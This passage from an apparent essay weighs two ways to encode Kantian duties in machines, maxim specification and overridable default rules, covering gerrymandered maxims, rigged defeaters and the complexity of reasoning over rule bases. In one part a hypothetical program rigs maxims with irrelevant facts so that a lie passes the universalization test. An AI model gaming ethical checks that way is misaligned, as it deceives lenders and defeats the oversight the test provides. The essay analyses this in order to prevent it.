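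If Kahn is right, a machine that stores the verdict "this maxim fails" must also store the beliefs on which the verdict depended. It must store the person's other maxims too, because Kahn thinks they also affect what someone can will. The machine would then have to retest the maxim for anyone who differed in those respects. Singh's proofs list their factual assumptions, so a program could do some of this.

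The builder would also have to decide whose beliefs count. A machine that advises a user might use the user's beliefs, while a machine that acts for itself has only its database. If the database wrongly described some group of people as less rational, Kahn's approach could change how the machine ought to treat them. So the builder has good reason to test types against carefully checked facts, whatever the correct reading of Kant.

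Kahn also thinks a person's duties depend on what they can do at the time. Suppose a runner sees a car heading toward a child but will get a cramp before she can reach the child. Kahn holds that she has no duty to rescue the child, though she still has a duty to try. A machine can't predict every such failure, so its builder should probably store the duty as a duty to try to help.

Kahn's account of general duties is closer to the view that general rules can be overridden. He takes "do not lie" to be a generalization about people, their circumstances and the maxims they usually adopt. It creates a presumption against lying, and only a large number of exceptions would discredit it. Korsgaard proposes that we revise a duty whenever we meet an exception. Kahn objects that children learn more and more exceptions as they grow up but later teach their own children the same short rules.

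However, a presumption of this kind is only evidence. If most maxims of breaking promises are impermissible, the promiser has reason to suspect this one, but that reason disappears once they have tested the actual maxim and it has passed. By contrast, a ground of obligation, in Timmermann's sense, still counts when a stronger ground prevails over it. So a builder who takes general duties from Kahn gets default rules but no explanation of why the friend is owed an apology.

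Kahn leaves open how specific a maxim has to be. Even if we test only the promiser's own maxim, we must still work out whether it mentions the lunch, the promise or only the danger.

### Right acts on bad maxims

Suppose an egoist with a lunch appointment comes across the dying person and stays to help because there may be a reward. Their maxim is to do whatever is best for themselves, and we may suppose it fails the test. But the rescue was surely permissible.

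The British philosopher Derek Parfit called such maxims mixed because people who act on them sometimes act rightly and sometimes wrongly. Hoesch and Sticker (2021), in *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*, distinguish several versions of his objection. The simplest is that Kant's formula implies that egoists act wrongly when they pay their debts. A Kantian can reply that the formula forbids acting on the egoistic maxim but does not classify the payment itself as right or wrong. Parfit answers that even the egoist's way of acting is not wrong when the egoist merely takes medicine or puts on warmer clothes.

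Hoesch and Sticker disagree. They argue that an egoist who takes medicine for a cold would also take it if someone else needed it to survive, and it is only luck that nobody does. They add that a reformed egoist might feel remorse for having been ready to do such things. This is a good reason to assess people's policies as well as their acts, but it is less clear that it shows anything wrong with taking the medicine when nobody else needs it.

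They think another version of the objection is more serious. If people can act both rightly and wrongly on the same maxim, we can't tell from the verdict on the maxim which acts are permissible. The friend at the restaurant may want to know whether it was all right to miss the lunch, whatever the absent guest's motives were.

Parfit's remedy is to treat a maxim as a description of one act that includes all the act's morally relevant features. Hoesch and Sticker object that the egoist and a saint who perform the same rescue would then have the same maxim, so we could no longer criticize the egoist's policy. They prefer Thomas Pogge and Sven Nyholm's proposal that an act is permissible if and only if someone could perform it on at least one permissible maxim. The egoist's rescue is permissible because someone could do the same thing to save a life. To prevent an absurdly detailed maxim from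 permitting almost anything, they require that a permissible maxim mention only morally relevant features, though it need not mention all of them.

A promise-keeping policy can stay fairly short if it covers only simple cases. Hoesch and Sticker argue that nobody could rationally will that everyone keep promises to friends no matter what, since a debtor might then spend the money he owes you on a promised favor to someone else. They propose keeping promises, even when this slightly disadvantages a third person, as long as no further goods are at stake. This maxim doesn't apply when someone is dying, so the promiser needs another maxim for that case. Millgram's complaint about catch-all clauses has less force here, because the "no further goods" clause limits the maxim to simple cases instead of adding unspecified exceptions. But a machine following the maxim would still need a list of the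 goods that count.

Hoesch and Sticker decide which features are relevant by asking what makes a difference to our reasons for wanting a state of affairs. When someone stands to gain a benefit, it matters how badly off they are, whether others need it more and whether they helped to produce it, but not what sex or color they are. Hoesch and Sticker accept that we must be able to judge some things better than others before we apply the formula. Like Timmons, they therefore rely on something other than the universalization test to determine relevance.

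This reply lets a machine test separately whether an act is permissible and whether the policy behind it is good. But it makes an act harder to forbid than a maxim, because one contradiction is enough to reject a maxim, while rejecting an act requires showing that no permissible maxim would allow it.

### What specification and defeat need to know

Specification requires the circumstance clause to include every feature, other than the act and its purpose, that should affect the verdict. If the builder leaves one out, the machine tests the wrong maxim, while adding an irrelevant one may make the maxim too narrow to cover the next case.

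When general rules can override one another, fewer facts have to be combined into a single description of the act. The default δ1 depends only on there being a promise, and δ2 depends only on someone dying without the promiser's help. The machine can also store the day of the week or the color of the stranger's coat without affecting the result, because no default refers to them.

Suppose the friend at the restaurant is diabetic and will die unless the promiser brings some insulin. The earlier verdict against walking on "in order to keep my word" doesn't settle this case, because the promiser would now be walking on to save the friend. A specifier has to notice the insulin, write a new maxim that includes both dangers and test it. On the defeat approach, the builder may not need a new description. If δ2 applies to any person who will die without help, it applies to the friend as well as the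 stranger. The machine then has two conflicting duties of rescue and no ranking between them, so it can detect the conflict but can't determine whom to save.

That advantage depends on the builder having chosen "someone will die without help" as a trigger. If the builder had chosen "someone is lying by the road" instead, the friend's danger would trigger nothing. Defeaters also depend on the builder's choices. If the machine doesn't check whether the friend has released the promiser, the promise continues to bind after the friend calls off the lunch.

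A trigger is itself a description that rests on other facts. Anscombe's example is a grocer who has potatoes carted to a customer's house and leaves them there. Normally, this means he has supplied the customer with potatoes. But exceptional circumstances can make that description false, and she thinks no theory can provide for all of them, since we can always imagine another. Similarly, saying "I promise to come to lunch" usually makes a promise, but not when an actor says it on stage. A builder can write a default rule that infers a promise from the words and another that blocks the inference on stage. The problem of exceptions therefore arises before the machine applies any duty, and both methods have to deal with it.

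Kant distinguishes two kinds of judgment, a distinction O'Neill discusses in connection with Herman. In determining judgment, we have a category and ask whether a particular thing belongs to it, for example whether this bird is a chaffinch. In reflecting judgment, we have only the particular thing and look for a category, as when we wonder what kind of bird it is. Kant drew the distinction for theoretical judgments, but it applies well enough here. Once the builder has chosen the triggers, a machine using defeat needs only determining judgment to apply them. A specifier who meets a new combination of facts may need reflecting judgment again before there is a maxim to test. The builder who uses defeat does this reflecting beforehand, when choosing the triggers, and if none of them fits an important new fact, the machine will not take that fact into account.

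### When two descriptions are logically equivalent

Two differently worded circumstance clauses may be true in exactly the same cases. Singh represents a circumstance as something that is true or false at each possible world. In Isabelle's logic, two such objects are identical if they agree at every world, so maxims with the same act, the same goal and equivalent circumstances are one maxim. Rewording "when someone will die without my help" as "when it is false that everyone will live without my help" therefore cannot change the verdict.

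A person's principles may differ even when they are logically equivalent. In a group of three friends, "I will come if at least two of us are free" is equivalent to "I will come unless at least two of us are busy", but someone could adopt one without noticing the equivalence. If the maxim is the principle the person really acts on, these might be two maxims. Singh's logic describes a reasoner who sees every equivalence, which does little harm in a case like this.

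A more serious difficulty is that what counts as equivalent depends on the facts the builder assumes to hold at every world. Suppose the builder assumes that Max is the only person who ever falls into the canal. "When someone has fallen into the canal" and "when Max has fallen into the canal" then become the same circumstance, although a Kantian would want to keep Max's name out of a maxim. Olson's logic avoids the trouble with names by replacing them with variables before the test.

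In the proofs about lies and jokes, Singh also assumes that the maxim's circumstances hold at every world, to focus on the worlds where they do. But any two clauses that hold at every world are equivalent. Suppose a builder makes the same assumption for two maxims of missing a promised lunch to help a stranger, who needs directions in one and is dying in the other. The two maxims are then identical and must get the same verdict, so adding the danger to the clause accomplishes nothing. Repairing the well-formedness condition would not change this. The builder would have to drop the assumption and check whether the proofs still work.

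Under defeat, wording doesn't affect whether a default applies, because in Horty's definition that depends only on whether the facts entail its premise. But two defaults with equivalent premises still count as separate defaults. Suppose a builder enters the duty to help twice, in the two wordings about someone dying, and later adds a rule that a patient's refusal of treatment excludes the first entry. The second entry still requires the promiser to intervene against the patient's wishes. The builder therefore has to check each new default for duplicates, whereas Singh's logic merges equivalent maxims automatically.

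## Can a maxim or an exception be rigged to get the wanted verdict?

People who can describe an act however they like can choose the description that gives the verdict they want. Singh's example is a man called John Doe, whose maxim is to lie for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. Few people have that name, so lenders could still trust borrowers even if everyone acted on the maxim, and it seems to pass the universalization test. Such a maxim is gerrymandered, meaning that details were added only so that it would pass. Singh counts this as a limitation and leaves it to later work to find rules of thumb, or a machine-learning method, for picking out the relevant circumstances.

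Rewording a maxim so that it passes Kant's test is not always cheating. Singh mentions critics who say that the test forbids a man to marry a man, because there would be no children if all men did so. Kantians often reply that the man's maxim really begins "When I love a man", and that its purpose is to share his life with the person he marries. Everyone could act on that maxim. The new clause gives the man's actual reason for marrying, unlike a clause that limits a maxim of lying to people with a certain name, since having that name is not a reason to lie.

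### How a narrow clause passes

A calculation with invented figures shows how the trick works. A lender makes one-year loans of 100 at 5% interest and has no other costs. If a share d of the loans is never repaid, the lender gets back 105 × (1 − d) for each 100 lent, and so avoids a loss as long as d is at most 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. Suppose that 30% of borrowers are short of money, that one in ten of those has a phone number ending in 7, and that one borrower in 10,000 is short of money and named John Doe.

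| Circumstance clause | Share of borrowers who lie | Returned per 100 lent | Does lending survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When I am short of money | 30% | 73.50 | No |
| When I am short of money and my phone number ends in 7 | 3% | 101.85 | Yes |
| When I am short of money and my name is John Doe | 0.01% | 104.99 | Yes |

The lender couldn't avoid a loss in the first case by charging more. Breaking even would take an interest rate of about 43%, which would drive away honest borrowers and leave a larger share of liars.

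The clause about phone numbers has nothing to do with lending, yet it changes the verdict. Nine similar clauses cover the other final digits. A maxim with any one of these clauses passes the test, but if all needy borrowers used the clause that fitted them, 30% of borrowers would lie and lending would end. The test doesn't rule this out because it only covers cases where everyone adopts the same maxim.

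The verdict also depends on the interest rate. A lender who charged 50% from the start, and kept its customers, would break even with a third of its loans unpaid, so even the plain maxim would pass. The honest borrowers would be covering the liars' defaults by paying the high rate, but a test based only on whether lending collapses would miss that.

Singh's formal definitions would not let John Doe's maxim pass in this way. In them a circumstance is true or false of a whole world, not of one person, so if everyone wills the maxim, everyone lies in any world where the circumstance holds. This removes the advantage of having a rare name, but it also prevents a builder from specifying that some people are short of money and others aren't. A builder could restore that distinction by moving the condition into the act, which does vary from person to person, but then the act could be "lie if your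 name is John Doe", and the maxim could again be tailored to pass.

### Banning names and dates

The simplest remedy is a rule about what a maxim may contain. *Formulating Maxims* argues that maxims should omit specifics such as names, dates and times, but claims only that this eliminates some of the test's wrong results. The rule excludes the John Doe maxim, and little is lost by omitting names, since a circumstance clause should tell people when to act and a person's name doesn't change from one occasion to the next. Times are harder to omit, because a promise to come to lunch is usually a promise to come at noon, but the maxim can refer to "the agreed time" instead.

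A rule against names in maxims does not prevent people from rigging them with general terms. Parfit imagined a thief whose maxim is to steal, whenever he can, from women dressed in white who are eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. Hardly anyone else will ever have the chance to act on this maxim, so almost nothing would change if everyone adopted it. The only name in it is the book's, and the thief could leave that out.

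### What the lender would know

Another reply is that everyone would know about a universal law. In Kant's example, the lenders laugh because they know what needy borrowers do. If everyone named John Doe lied to get loans, lenders would know that too. They would ask applicants for their names and turn the John Does away, so the maxim would defeat its own purpose however rare the name was. Singh's proof about the murderer at the door similarly assumes that once a maxim is universal, anyone who believes that another person thinks the maxim's circumstances hold will expect that person to act on it.

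Because of that assumption, the reply fails when the lender can't tell who is in the circumstances. A lender can learn an applicant's name or phone number from a form, but not whether the applicant dreamed about a horse last night. Asking wouldn't help, since people who lie about repaying would also lie about their dreams. Suppose that 3% of borrowers are short of money and had that dream. The lender knows that these people lie but can't tell who they are. It still makes 1.85 on each 100 lent, so it goes on lending. The maxim passes because the circumstances it specifies are rare and the lender can't detect them.

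*False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) discusses harmless maxims that seem to fail Kant's test, such as "I'll withdraw all my savings on April 15th". If everybody did this, the banks would run out of money. The paper claims that such maxims can be repaired, for example by adding suitable conditions, without letting bad maxims pass the test.

One such clause might be "provided that the bank can pay". If everyone acted on the repaired maxim, some customers would get their savings and the rest would wait. A false promiser might similarly add "provided that the lender believes me". But lenders would know that borrowers lie whenever they are believed, so they would not believe them. The condition would never hold, and nobody would get a loan. The repair therefore saves the harmless maxim but not the false promise. The dream clause still passes unless it is ruled out as not "appropriate",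 and explaining why it is inappropriate requires some view of which circumstances matter.

### Testing the reason behind the clause

O'Neill answers that the test applies to the principle a person sincerely acts on. This defeats most human attempts at rigging. If John Doe would have told the same lie had his name been Smith, his name is not part of his maxim.

A machine raises a different difficulty, because it could rig maxims without dishonesty. Suppose a program looking for a way to get a loan keeps trying maxims until one passes. It can add irrelevant facts about the borrower until the clause is narrow enough. If each fact is true of half the population and the facts are independent, three of them reduce the share of people the clause covers from 30% to 3.75%, which is below the lender's limit. The program then does act on the narrow maxim, in the sense that it applied that rule.

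The program would have found a different clause for a borrower with different facts, so its policy is "when I need money, find a clause that passes and then lie". That policy covers all 30% and fails. Forschler argues in *From Supervenience to “Universal Law”* that choosing a particular maxim commits a person to more general ones, which also have to pass. A builder can apply this by testing the procedure that selects maxims as well as the maxims it produces.

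Sneddon (2011), in *A New Kantian Response to Maxim-Fiddling*, finds the earlier replies unsatisfactory and develops another from the first two formulas of the categorical imperative. This reply draws on a neglected Kantian idea of an offense against morality itself. It suggests that someone who designs a maxim to pass does wrong by designing it, whatever they go on to do.

Forschler also makes a more radical proposal. He thinks Kant confused two kinds of universality. If certain conditions justify an act, they should justify it for any possible person in those conditions. Under Kant's formula, we instead imagine what would happen in one world where everyone adopts the maxim. On Forschler's view, John Doe apparently has to consider every possible case, including a world where all borrowers are named John Doe and his lie would fail. But taken strictly, this standard also rules out harmless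 maxims. A dentist who buys food instead of growing it couldn't do so in a world of only dentists. Forschler writes of maximizing the probability that people achieve their rational ends, which might excuse the dentist. But if improbable cases count for less, having a rare name again makes John Doe's lie easier to justify.

None of this works against Parfit's thief if he is a whimsical kleptomaniac who really does steal only from strawberry-eating readers in white. Parfit would instead ignore the thief's own maxim and test the morally relevant description of the act, perhaps "stealing from someone no richer than me, merely for my own amusement". A blog post, *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010), objects that this is circular, because Parfit needs some earlier moral theory to say which features are relevant. Parfit himself does not allow a Kantian to say that lying is wrong because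 nobody could will that everyone lie, and then that nobody could will it because lying is wrong. A commenter replies that Kantians can treat moral salience as basic, as they may already do with the principle that nobody is an exception. That seems a fair defense of Kant's theory, but a builder would still need a list of the salient features.

### The most general reasons

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, try to prevent tailoring through the way they define an agent's reasons. In their notation, C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a) means that agent a regards conditions C as justifying act A. They call this an action plan. Their generalization principle permits a plan only if:

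◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". So the agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could have this plan while the agent's own reasons still held and the agent still acted on them.

In their example, someone steals a watch from an open display because they want it and can get away with taking it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would install security measures and the thief could no longer get away with it, so the plan would fail. The contradiction affects one of the thief's reasons, while in Korsgaard's reading it affects the purpose. Kim and colleagues want machines to settle the factual part from evidence, for example by asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft.

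John Doe can still pass the formula by including his name in C. He is excluded by the instruction for filling in C, which should be the "most general set of conditions" that the agent takes as justifying the act. The thief's plan therefore refers to an item, not a watch. A builder could apply this instruction by deleting each condition in turn and asking whether the agent would still consider the act justified. This would remove the phone number and the dream about the horse.

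The instruction allows honest exceptions. Kim and colleagues consider an ambulance that uses its siren whenever this would get it to its destination sooner. If every ambulance did this on every trip, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, and the plan would fail. A designer could add the condition "when a patient is in danger", which would pass the deletion check if the designer doesn't think that saving time alone justifies the siren.

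They also admit that a real thief's reasons would be more complicated. The thief may care that the shop can easily bear the loss, that no employee will suffer for it and that they themselves won't feel guilty. Adding the condition about the shop to the maxim doesn't help the thief, because widespread theft would undermine it. But widespread theft might not undermine the condition about guilt.

Parfit's kleptomaniac still passes, because he really does regard the strawberries and the white dress as part of his justification. But Kim and colleagues also have a utility maximization principle and an autonomy principle. The autonomy principle forbids plans that the agent must rationally believe to be inconsistent with another person's ethical plans, unless that person gives informed consent. If the woman intends to pay for her strawberries with the money in her wallet, stealing that money violates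 the principle. This verdict doesn't depend on how many other people steal, so narrowing the clause doesn't change it.

McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, objects that the autonomy principle is too strict. If two guests at a party both want the last piece of brie, the one who reaches it first does nothing wrong by taking it, even though that frustrates the other's plan. Someone therefore has to decide which plans count, and that decision can also be rigged.

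McDonald also doubts that machines can apply the generalization principle, because they would have to judge what it is rational to believe and what an agent takes as a justification. He was writing in 2022, and language models can now readily suggest the reasons behind an act, but a builder would still have to check those suggestions, especially if the same model benefits from a narrow clause.

His other criticism still applies. The principle tests only whether everyone could have the plan, not whether anyone could rationally will that everyone have it. A world where everyone ignores people in need is unpleasant but possible, so the maxim of walking past the dying person would pass. Kim and colleagues would have to rely on their utility principle to reject it.

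### Leaving circumstances out

Olson leaves circumstances, the part of the maxim where John Doe put his name, out of maxims because people could tailor them. A maxim in Olson's logic has the form For(φ₁, φ₂), where φ₁ is an act or omission and φ₂ is its purpose. Olson agrees that context matters in moral reasoning and plans to look for a safe way to put circumstances back.

In the main example, Karli makes a false promise to Jan in order to get money to travel. To universalize the maxim, Olson replaces the names with variables:

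∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)))

The law is then that everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to somebody. It cannot mention Karli by name, and it covers even travelers who could pay from their savings.

Olson's overly strict premise about trust also keeps a maxim from passing just because few people would act on it. If a single false promise ends all belief in promises to repay, one liar in 10,000 people does as much damage as 30% of people lying. The planned quantifiers for "few" and "most" would make the premise more realistic, but they would also make rare maxims harmless again.

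Someone rigging a maxim could then move the detail from the circumstances into the purpose. Karli might promise falsely "in order to get money to watch an eclipse from a lighthouse". Olson assumes that at least one other person shares Karli's purpose, because she can never be certain that nobody does. One other person is enough if a single lie destroys trust, but not if it takes many lies.

A maxim can also be rigged through its description of the act. Olson points out that murdering Jan could be truthfully described as destroying a collection of cells, and that the maxim might then be permissible. The proof about murder uses the premise that killing a rival gets Karli a secure job only if nobody kills Karli. If the act is described as "destroy a collection of cells", that premise does not apply, and no contradiction follows unless the machine's builder adds that destroying these cells kills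 someone. A machine with little information about an act will therefore tend to permit it. Olson looks to O'Neill and Herman for possible ways to choose the proper description.

Olson's comparison of a murderer with a surgeon depends only on their purposes. The surgeon's patient is willing, but the argument doesn't use that fact. If every surgeon cut unwilling patients to save their lives, the cutting would still save lives, so the logic as it stands separates surgery from murder but not from forced surgery. Olson says that rational agents must be both alive and free to will anything, but includes only the requirement that they be alive. Adding a premise about freedom might rule out forced surgery.

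Dropping the circumstance clause removes other distinctions too. Using the siren to arrive sooner is the same maxim whether or not the ambulance has a patient in danger, so Olson's logic must give both cases the same verdict. To separate them, the designer would have to change the purpose to "save the patient". In the lunch case, "I will miss a lunch in order to save a life" seems to pass because its purpose mentions the emergency, but the promiser cannot add "and nobody else can help", so the verdict is the same when another rescuer is already in the water. Somebody could invent an act such as "miss a lunch that only I can miss to save a life", but inventing acts brings back the freedom that Olson wanted to remove.

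### Rigging a defeater

An exception that overrides a general rule is easier to rig than one written into a maxim. A tailored maxim at least has to pass the universalization test, whereas a default rule takes effect as soon as someone adds it to the theory. In the default theory for the lunch promise, δ1 is the rule that someone who has promised to go to lunch goes. If J means that the promiser's name is John Doe, the builder can add J → Out(δ1), which excludes δ1 for everyone with that name, without working out how many John Does there are.

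Raising a default's priority is just as simple. Let I mean that going to lunch is inconvenient, and let δ5 = I → ¬G be a default for staying away when it is. If δ5 ranks below δ1, the promise defeats it. If the builder reverses that one ranking, so that δ1 < δ5, the only stable scenario for an inconvenient lunch is {δ5}, and the promiser stays at home.

A rigged priority also affects more cases than a tailored maxim does. It applies to every inconvenient lunch, whoever made the promise. If the builder has ranked a duty to return phone calls below δ1, inconvenience now outranks that duty too, because the ordering is transitive.

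Crude rigging of this kind is easy to find, because an auditor can list every default that excludes δ1 or ranks above it and will notice the name "John Doe". A loosened trigger is harder to notice. The default δ2, for helping someone who will die without help, deserves its high rank. But if the machine counts any complaint of feeling faint as such a danger, the promiser can get out of almost any promised lunch, even though the default and its priority both look reasonable.

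### Testing the defeaters

A builder could accept only defeaters that pass the universalization test, which requires turning each one into a maxim. For δ5, the maxim could be to stay away from an inconvenient lunch in order to keep the promise's benefit without the trouble. This maxim fails the test, so the builder would reject δ5's higher rank. But a default has no purpose, so whoever writes the maxim has to supply one, and might instead write "in order to rest before my charity work tomorrow."

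The defeater for John Doe passes for the same reason his maxim about lying does. Testing defeaters therefore blocks broad excuses but not narrow ones, unless the builder has already solved the problem of tailored maxims.

Narrow excuses also add up. Suppose the rule base contains a duty to repay loans, and someone proposes a defeater that releases the 3% of borrowers who are short of money and have a phone number ending in 7. The lender stays in business, so the defeater passes. A second defeater would release borrowers who become seriously ill, another 2%. If both are in force and the groups don't overlap, the lender gets back only 99.75 for each 100 lent, and lending stops. If the builder tests each new defeater together with those already accepted, the illness rule fails because the phone-number rule was accepted first. If the builder tests each one alone, both pass and lending ends.

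A stricter condition works better. The builder could accept a defeater only if the maxim of ignoring it fails the test. Going to lunch while someone dies fails, so the danger to a life qualifies as a defeater. "When I have promised and my name is John Doe, I will go to lunch in order to keep my word" passes, so the name does not qualify. Narrowing the clause no longer helps the rigger, because it makes a contradiction harder to find, and the defeater is accepted only if there is one. Someone using specification could apply the same condition before adding an exception to a circumstance clause.

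This condition also excludes some good exceptions. A seriously ill borrower who repays anyway does nothing wrong, so illness would not release anyone from a loan, although many people think it sometimes should. A friend's call to cancel lunch would not count as an exception either, since the promiser may still go to the restaurant. The builder can deal with the cancelled lunch by treating release as part of what a promise is, so that δ1 applies only to promises still in force.

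Someone could also use a narrow clause to keep a good defeater out of the rule base. Suppose the promiser's phone number ends in 3 and the proposed maxim is "When someone whose number ends in 7 will die without my help, I will go to lunch in order to keep my word." If everyone acted on it, the promiser could still count on being rescued, so the maxim seems to pass and the duty to help people with such numbers is never added. The builder can prevent this by first testing the maxim without the phone number, then requiring a reason for each added condition.

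## How large does the rule base become, and how long does a query take?

Somebody has to write, test and store every maxim and defeater, so the length of the rule base matters. Horty's result on precedent suggests that exceptions and priorities can record the same decisions, but one record may be much longer than the other. A builder must also consider how long the machine takes to answer a query about what to do in a given case, and how long people take to change a rule when they find a mistake or a missing exception. Improving one of these three can make another worse.

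### Counting cases, maxims and rules

One possible rule base is a table that holds a verdict for every possible case. If the machine describes a case by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a promise, whether someone's life is in danger and whether another rescuer is there, the table has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, entries. Each added feature doubles that number, so 20 features give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Somebody who judged one entry a minute, day and night, would need about two years to complete the larger table.

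Neither method requires such a table, because a maxim or a default mentions only some of the features. With 20 features, a circumstance clause that fixes three leaves 17 open, so it covers 2¹⁷ = 131,072 complete descriptions. A builder would need the whole table only if every feature could change the effect of every other. Dancy's view that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another would bring a builder closer to needing it.

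Exceptions cause another kind of growth when each requires two conditions. Suppose a danger to a stranger's life excuses the promiser from lunch only if nobody else can help, and a sick child does so only if no sitter is free. With defeat, the builder writes the general duty and one rule for each exception, which makes three rules here and n + 1 rules for n exceptions.

A specifier who may write only plain lists of conditions, joined by "and", needs more. The promiser should go to lunch only if neither exception applies, and each can fail in two ways, so it takes four lists to cover the cases:

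- nobody's life is in danger, and my child is well;
- nobody's life is in danger, and a sitter is free;
- someone else can help, and my child is well;
- someone else can help, and a sitter is free.

Each added exception doubles the number of maxims, because the specifier has to write every existing maxim twice, once for each way the new exception can fail to apply. So n exceptions take 2ⁿ maxims. Ten exceptions take 1,024 maxims, compared with 11 rules if the exceptions override a general rule.

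Choosing the lists differently cannot reduce their number. Consider the cases in which exactly one of the two conditions for each exception holds. There are 2ⁿ of them, and the promiser should go to lunch in all of them. Suppose one list covered two of these cases. They must differ over some exception. In one, say, a life is in danger but someone else can help, and in the other nobody is in danger and nobody else could help. The list cannot include a condition about danger or other helpers, since that condition would be false in one of the two cases. The list therefore also covers a case where a life is in danger and nobody else can help, and the promiser would wrongly go to lunch. So each of the 2ⁿ cases needs its own list.

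The exponential growth disappears if a clause may say "not both", because one maxim is then enough: "When I have promised, and it is not both true that a life is in danger and that nobody else can help, and not both true that my child is ill and that no sitter is free, I will go." Singh's definitions allow this, since a circumstance can be any statement that is true or false at a world. A specifier limited to plain lists can get the same effect by defining "emergency" as a danger to life that nobody else can deal with, then writing "there is no emergency". This takes n definitions and one maxim, which is n + 1 entries again. The exponential count therefore comes from a poor notation, and a builder can avoid it.

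Whether duties share exceptions has a larger effect on the size of the rule base. Suppose fifty duties all have the same 20 exceptions. Writing every exception into every duty produces 50 × 20 = 1,000 exception clauses. If exceptions override the duties instead, the rule base needs 50 + 20 = 70 rules and an ordering that places the exceptions above the duties. But one ordering may not work for every duty, since a sick child may excuse someone from a lunch but not from performing an operation. If priorities have to be set pair by pair, there are up to 1,000 of them, enough to cancel the saving.

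| Rule base | Specification | Defeat |
|---|---|---|
| One duty, ten two-part exceptions, plain lists only | 1,024 maxims | 11 rules |
| The same, with "not both" allowed | 1 maxim with ten "not both" parts | 11 rules |
| Fifty duties, 20 shared exceptions | 1,000 exception clauses | 70 rules and one ranking of the two groups |
| The same, with priorities set pair by pair | 1,000 exception clauses | 70 rules and up to 1,000 priorities |
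| The same, with the exceptions gathered under one name | 50 maxims and one definition that lists the 20 exceptions | 70 rules and one ranking of the two groups |

The last row shows that a specifier can also define the exceptions once and reuse them across maxims. If "excused" means that one of the 20 exceptions holds, each of the 50 maxims needs only the extra words "and I am not excused". This clause is not the kind of catch-all Millgram objected to, because the definition of "excused" fixes exactly when it applies.

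### How hard a query is

Computer scientists measure a query's difficulty by how its worst-case running time grows with the size of the rule base. This growth differs greatly among the logics a builder might use.

| Question | Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Does a conclusion follow in classical propositional logic? | coNP-complete | One counterexample proves a "no", but finding it may take very long. |
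| Does some extension of a default theory contain it? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | The program has to search for the right defaults, and checking each choice raises entailment questions of its own. |
| Does every extension contain it? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | The same, but the search is for an extension that lacks the conclusion. |
| Does it follow in propositional defeasible logic? | Linear time | A rule base twice as long takes about twice the time. |

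Classical propositional logic joins simple statements with "and", "or" and "not". A program can check whether the rules and facts entail "go" by trying every combination of true and false, but 20 open statements already have over a million combinations. A "no" answer is easy to verify with one combination that makes all the rules and facts true and "go" false. Problems whose "no" answers are easy to verify form the class coNP. Entailment is coNP-complete, which means that it belongs to this class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it. No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In practice, programs called SAT solvers handle many large problems quickly.

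Reiter's default logic is harder. According to the survey *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010), Georg Gottlob and Jonathan Stillman independently worked out in 1992 how hard its main questions are. To tell a bold reasoner whether "go" appears in some extension, a program has to find a set of defaults that fit together, then confirm that they support "go" and that nothing contradicts them. Each of those checks is an entailment question, but even if the program could answer every entailment question instantly, it would still have to search for the set. Stillman (1992), in *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics*, found that such queries are no easier when all the defaults are "normal", meaning that, like "I promised, so I go", they apply whenever their conclusion is consistent with everything else.

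Queries are hard partly because rules conflict. Rintanen (1998), in *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics*, points out that each conflict may double the number of extensions, so 20 unranked conflicts can produce more than a million. Priorities might therefore speed up queries as well as settle conflicts. Rintanen studied three ways of adding priorities to Reiter's logic. In two of them, a complete ranking of the defaults lowers the complexity by one level, and if the rules are also simple enough, many queries become fast. A partial ranking brings no similar gain. In the third logic, even a complete ranking doesn't help in general. Horty's theory is not one of the three, so the results are only a guide to it. They suggest that a builder who ranks all 70 rules may get faster answers than one who ranks only the pairs likely to conflict, but the builder would also have to rank duties that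 seldom conflict, such as returning phone calls and watering a neighbor's plants.

Converting the defaults in advance may not make later queries easy. *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms* (2011) finds that cautious default reasoning stays at the same level of difficulty after such preparation, as long as the prepared rule base is not enormously longer than the original. If the standard conjectures about complexity classes are true, some default theories have no translation into classical rules of reasonable length. This is the strongest storage argument for overriding general rules, but it applies only to theories that use default logic's full power, and a list of duties with exceptions usually doesn't.

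### Defeasible logic and its limits

Maher proves in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that another logic of defeat, defeasible logic, avoids these difficulties. It has facts, strict rules, defeasible rules, priorities and defeaters, which Maher defines narrowly as rules that can block a conclusion but never support one. A conclusion follows defeasibly if some rule supports it and every applicable rule for the opposite conclusion loses to a stronger rule for the original one.

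For the lunch promise, the builder could write three rules: "promised ⇒ go", "danger ⇒ help" and "help ⇒ not go", with the last ranked above the first. The program starts with two facts, a promise and a danger, and crosses them off the rules' lists of conditions. The first two rules now have no conditions left, so they support "go" and "help". Nothing opposes "help", so the program accepts it and crosses it off the third rule, which then supports "not go". The third rule outranks the first, so the program concludes that the promiser should help and not go to lunch.

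When the program finds that it cannot establish a statement, it deletes every rule that has that statement as a condition. It crosses off each condition written in the rules at most once, so the running time is proportional to the length of the rule base. The program must first turn priorities and defeaters into ordinary rules, but Maher shows that this lengthens the rule base only by a constant factor.

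This speed comes with limitations. Priorities count only between rules with opposite conclusions, and "help" is not the opposite of "go". If the builder had written only the first two rules and ranked "danger ⇒ help" above "promised ⇒ go", the ranking would have had no effect, and the program would have concluded that the promiser should both help and go to lunch. When two opposed rules have no ranking, the program accepts neither conclusion, whereas default logic explores both. Rules can also contain only simple statements and their negations.

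These limits add entries for the fifty duties. A rule about danger contradicts "go to lunch" only if it concludes "do not go to lunch", so contradicting "repay the loan" takes another rule. Covering 20 exceptions this way would take 1,000 rules. The builder can instead write 20 rules by which an exception establishes "excused", and fifty defeaters by which "excused" blocks one duty each. With the fifty duties, that makes 120 rules and no priorities.

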